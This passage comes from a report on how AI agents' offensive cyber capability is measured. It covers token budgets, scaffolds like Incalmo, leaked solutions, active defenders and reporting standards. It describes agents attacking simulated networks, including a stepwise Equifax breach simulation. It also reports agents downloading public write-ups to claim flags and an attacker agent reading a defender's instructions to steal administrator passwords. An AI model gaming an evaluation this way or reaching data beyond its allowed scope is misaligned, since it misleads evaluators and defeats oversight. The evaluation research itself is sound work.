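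All ten models tested on the capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, as were three of the five models tested on The Last Ones at 100 million. The threshold was lenient. A model counted as still improving if it gained at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, which is about a third of a step on The Last Ones. The oldest model, Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, the newer Mythos checkpoint, levelled off. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that Sonnet 4.5 had reached the limit of its ability, while the Mythos checkpoint already had a high average.

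A low budget can also hide progress between generations of models, because an old model and a new one may get similar scores if every run stops before the hard part. On the capture-the-flag tasks, newer models solved more of the hard tasks and solved them more consistently. There is less evidence for chains than for isolated tasks, because The Last Ones is a single network and each model had five runs on it in this dataset.

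Evaluators could split the same total budget across several shorter attempts. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs of a tenth the length, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. At the largest budgets, the ten short runs gained only 2.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierMath, and at smaller budgets the single long run did better. They did not make this comparison on the cyber tasks, but splitting the budget probably works poorly for chains, because ten runs of 10 million tokens may all stop in the outer part of a network that one run of 100 million would cross.

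#### Tokens, turns, time and money

Evaluators limit effort in different units, and each one favours different agents.

| Limit | What it makes equal | What it leaves unequal |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | The amount of text the model reads and writes | Models divide text into tokens differently, and some evaluators count only output |
| Turns | The number of times the model can act | One turn may contain a single command or a long script |
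| Time | How long the attack lasts | A fast model gets more done, and a slow connection counts against the agent |
| Money | What the attacker pays | Prices differ between providers and change after the test |

Limits on turns, tokens and time can't be converted into one another at a fixed rate. Published tests on SWE-Bench Pro allow between 50 and 250 turns. McFadyen and colleagues estimated from their own runs that these limits correspond to about 473,000 and 16 million tokens, so five times as many turns meant 34 times as many tokens, probably because the model rereads a growing history at every turn. On TerminalBench, raising the time limit about 20-fold, from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours, increased token use only about eightfold.

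Readers often cannot attempt a conversion because the sources don't report the limits. Of 61 published sources on the benchmarks in the study, 42 gave no token limit, 47 gave no time limit and 57 gave no limit on turns. Some of those tests may not have had such limits, but every test has a number of runs per task, and 34 of the sources left that out too.

Very long runs can also lose information when the scaffold summarises the history to fit the model's context window. In sessions of more than eight hours, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that the summaries dropped credentials and scan results, so the agent rescanned machines and repeated attacks it had already completed. Saving the findings for each machine in a file reduced the problem but did not remove it.

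### The software around the model

Incalmo is the clearest example of how much a scaffold can change a chain score, although its models are now old. In Incalmo, a model gives high-level orders and ordinary programs carry them out. The model can give five kinds of order: scanning a network, searching a captured machine for information, moving to another machine, gaining more rights and copying data out. To carry out a move, a program looks up possible routes in an attack graph, picks an exploit from a library and runs it.

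In a simulation of the 2017 Equifax breach, Sonnet 4 first took over a web server that didn't help it get any further. It then tried a second server and ordered a search, which returned login details for the company's databases. Finally, it gave orders to move to the databases and copy out their contents.

Singer and colleagues compared Incalmo with the best plain command-line setup they could find. Both used Sonnet 4, and each had five 75-minute attempts per network.

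| Result | With Incalmo | Plain command line |
|---|---|---|
| At least one critical asset in any attempt | 37 of 40 networks | 3 of 40 |
| At least one critical asset in every attempt | 28 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| At least half of the critical assets, all attempts combined | 21 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| All critical assets, all attempts combined | 9 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

The difference is large on every measure, but a reader who saw only "37 of 40" might not realise that Incalmo obtained every asset on fewer than a quarter of the networks. In some runs the model stopped after obtaining one asset without checking the attack graph for other routes. On the three networks where it always failed, it needed to scan again from inside, but it did not seem to take into account that a scan from a different position could reveal different machines. The extra software did not prevent this failure to find links.

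Incalmo also made different models' scores similar. Ten models each succeeded on six to nine of ten representative networks, and the smaller models did about as well as the larger ones. A scaffold that handles much of the task is useful for estimating what an attacker with good software could do, but it is poor for comparing models.

The zero success rate without high-level orders slightly overstates the importance of those orders, because the models in that condition could use only 19 fixed low-level actions. Large models with an unrestricted command line obtained at least some data on two of the ten networks. A better test replaced Incalmo's programs with agents built on Claude Sonnet 3.5. When these agents handled all five kinds of action, the attack failed on all three networks tried. When an agent replaced only one program, the attack could still succeed on all three, depending on which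 program was replaced.

Anthropic, whose staff took part in the research, notes that some of Incalmo's tools were also built with the test scenarios in mind and that an attacker would need new tools for real networks.

Newer models need less of this help. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the Equifax simulation in some attempts with only a command line, which Sonnet 3.5 could not do. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 with a general scaffold called CAI on eight networks from MHBench, the collection built for Incalmo. Opus 4.6 captured 67 of 164 flags in 60-minute sessions, including every flag on four small and medium networks. CAI with Sonnet 4 had made almost no progress in the earlier tests. The comparison is loose, however, because the later networks had 2 to 30 machines and the earlier ones had at least 22.

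Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones with a simple scaffold and standard attack tools, so it did not need a separate planner. A better scaffold might still have raised its score, since coaching and a different scaffold changed GPT-5.5's results on ExploitBench considerably.

### Write-ups and leaked answers

An agent can complete a chain without discovering it if somebody has published the solution. On Dante, a team of Opus 4.6 agents captured 19 of 27 flags, while a single agent captured 14. When Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues checked the run, they found that the team had downloaded public write-ups. They could verify only 14 of the team's flags, which made the verified scores equal. Without that check, they might have attributed the five extra flags to teamwork.

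Memorised solutions are harder to catch than downloaded ones because the record shows no download. Singer and colleagues thought the early failures on MHBench suggested that the models had not seen similar attacks in training. But they released the networks and Incalmo's code, and warned that later models might train on them. Memorisation, as well as better skills, could therefore have helped Opus 4.6 get its 67 flags.

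In *VEX-BENCH*, Shi, Tsien and colleagues (2026) took several precautions against both problems. Their benchmark does not test chains. In each of its 75 cases, the agent has to decide whether a known flaw in a third-party component affects the software that uses it.

- Each agent worked in an isolated container that held neither the answers nor the scoring files.
- The project's version history was missing from the container, because later changes to the code could give the answer away.
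- Security experts worked out the answers themselves instead of copying them from public records, so an agent could search the web for background without finding the solution.
- The developers also looked for signs that the public discussions behind the cases revealed the answers, or that models had memorised them, and found no meaningful evidence of either.

The third precaution would help most on a cyber range, where evaluators can build a new network from known flaws and keep its attack routes private. The precaution becomes less effective once the network is public. Shi and colleagues have released their data, so even their precautions may not work for future models.

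A range also has to prevent the agent from reading information it isn't meant to have. VEX-Bench runs no tests, so the agent can't tamper with them, but a chain evaluation needs an automatic check of the target, kept where the agent can't reach it. In one of their experiments with defenders, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran the attacker and defender from the same machine. The attacker read the defender's instructions, which contained administrator passwords for the whole network, and used those passwords to get past the defences. The researchers then moved the two agents to separate machines.

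AISI now runs its agents without internet access, as it did on Zero Energy. This stops them from downloading a solution, but it also prevents them from looking up documentation and exploit code that a real attacker could find.

### Networks without defenders

Most ranges let an agent scan, guess passwords and crash services without consequences. If a defender had a 5% chance of stopping the attacker at each of 32 steps, only 19% of otherwise successful runs would finish.

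Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues measured the effect of a defender by running the same attacks with and without one. The attacker was always Opus 4.6, and the defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model meant to run on an organisation's own computers. Defenders could change settings, close connections and replace passwords during the attack.

The first two networks in the table come from MHBench. The other two are private training exercises from the company CYBER RANGES, in which the defender had a 30-minute head start, a map of the network and every administrator password.

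| Network | Defence | No defender | Opus 4.6 defending | alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 6 machines | One agent on a web server | 6 of 6 flags | 4 | 4 |
| Small, 6 machines | An agent on every machine, or one controlling them all | 6 of 6 flags | 0 | 0 |
| Large, 30 machines | One agent on one machine, in three different places | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 | 18 to 20 |
| Large, 30 machines | An agent on every machine, or one controlling them all | 20 of 30 flags | 0 | 0 |
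| Company | Agents with access to the whole network | 11 of 13 machines | 6 | 11 |
| Two public bodies | Agents with access to the whole network | 16 machines | 0 | 0 |

For some defences, the paper's table does not support the summary's claim that defenders reduced attacker success to between 0% and 55%. One defending agent on one machine made almost no difference on the large network, because the attacker used one of the other nine identical web servers. On the company network, alias2-mini left the attacker with as many machines as before. It detected the attack in about 20 minutes but never changed the passwords, and it later locked itself out.

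The zeros on the large network are also less impressive than they look, because the defenders blocked all incoming connections by default, which made every server unreachable. A real company could not do this without cutting off its customers and staff. VAST's checks require that ordinary use still works after a repair, and defenders should have to meet the same requirement.

The undefended attack on the last network ran much longer than the defended ones, which makes their results hard to compare. It took about 48 hours over several sessions to capture all 16 machines, and only three were captured in the first session, which lasted just over four hours. The defended runs ended after 4 hours 39 minutes and 6 hours 53 minutes, when the attacker stopped making progress, so the fairer comparison is closer to three machines against none than to 16 against none. In alias2-mini's case, strong passwords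 that were already in place kept the attacker out. The model had put its firewall rules on its own machine and watched the wrong part of the network.

The company network best shows how a defender can break one link in a chain and create another. The defender, Opus 4.6, replaced the passwords of all the company's accounts, so the attacker could no longer use the old ones. But it left the default password on the monitoring system, which had recorded the defender's commands. The attacker logged in there, read a new administrator password from the records and took control of the company's accounts. The attack took about 12 hours instead of four.

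It is doubtful that the defense also reduced the number of captured machines. The count fell from 11 without the defense to six with it, but the 11 comes from the better of two undefended sessions. The other also ended with six captured machines, partly because some workstations crashed.

These experiments show that active defence can greatly change an attacker's result, but they don't reliably measure the size of the effect. Each defended condition seems to have had only one run. The attacker was also noisy, despite instructions to be stealthy, so a quieter one might have done better. The research team included staff of Alias Robotics, which develops alias2-mini, and of CYBER RANGES.

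*CyberPersistBench* (2026), a larger test, covers built-in protections instead of an active defender. It tests whether an agent that has already broken in can arrange to keep its access. On the same 128 tasks, with three attempts at each, switching on the system's own security controls lowered agents' success rates by 13.3 to 29.7 percentage points, leaving them at 5.5% to 13.3%. The agents often treated a blocked command as an ordinary error and tried small variations instead of another method. Keeping access is only one stage of an attack, but these results suggest that scores from a range with protections switched off, as some were on Zero Energy, may not carry over to a network that uses them.

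### What a chain evaluation should report

A reader can interpret a chain score only if the evaluators publish the conditions behind it. At a minimum, they should report:

- the number of networks, the runs and completions on each, an interval for the completion rate, and any runs they excluded and why;
- the limits on tokens, turns, time and money, the score at several budgets, and what ended each unfinished run;
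- the scaffold and its tools, including any part that plans, chooses exploits or stores findings, and any messages from a person during the run;
- what the agent knew at the start and what it learned about its progress;
- whether it had internet access, what anyone had published about the network before the model's training ended, and how they checked for copied solutions;
- which protections and defenders were active, how the same agent did without them, and whether the network still worked for its ordinary users.
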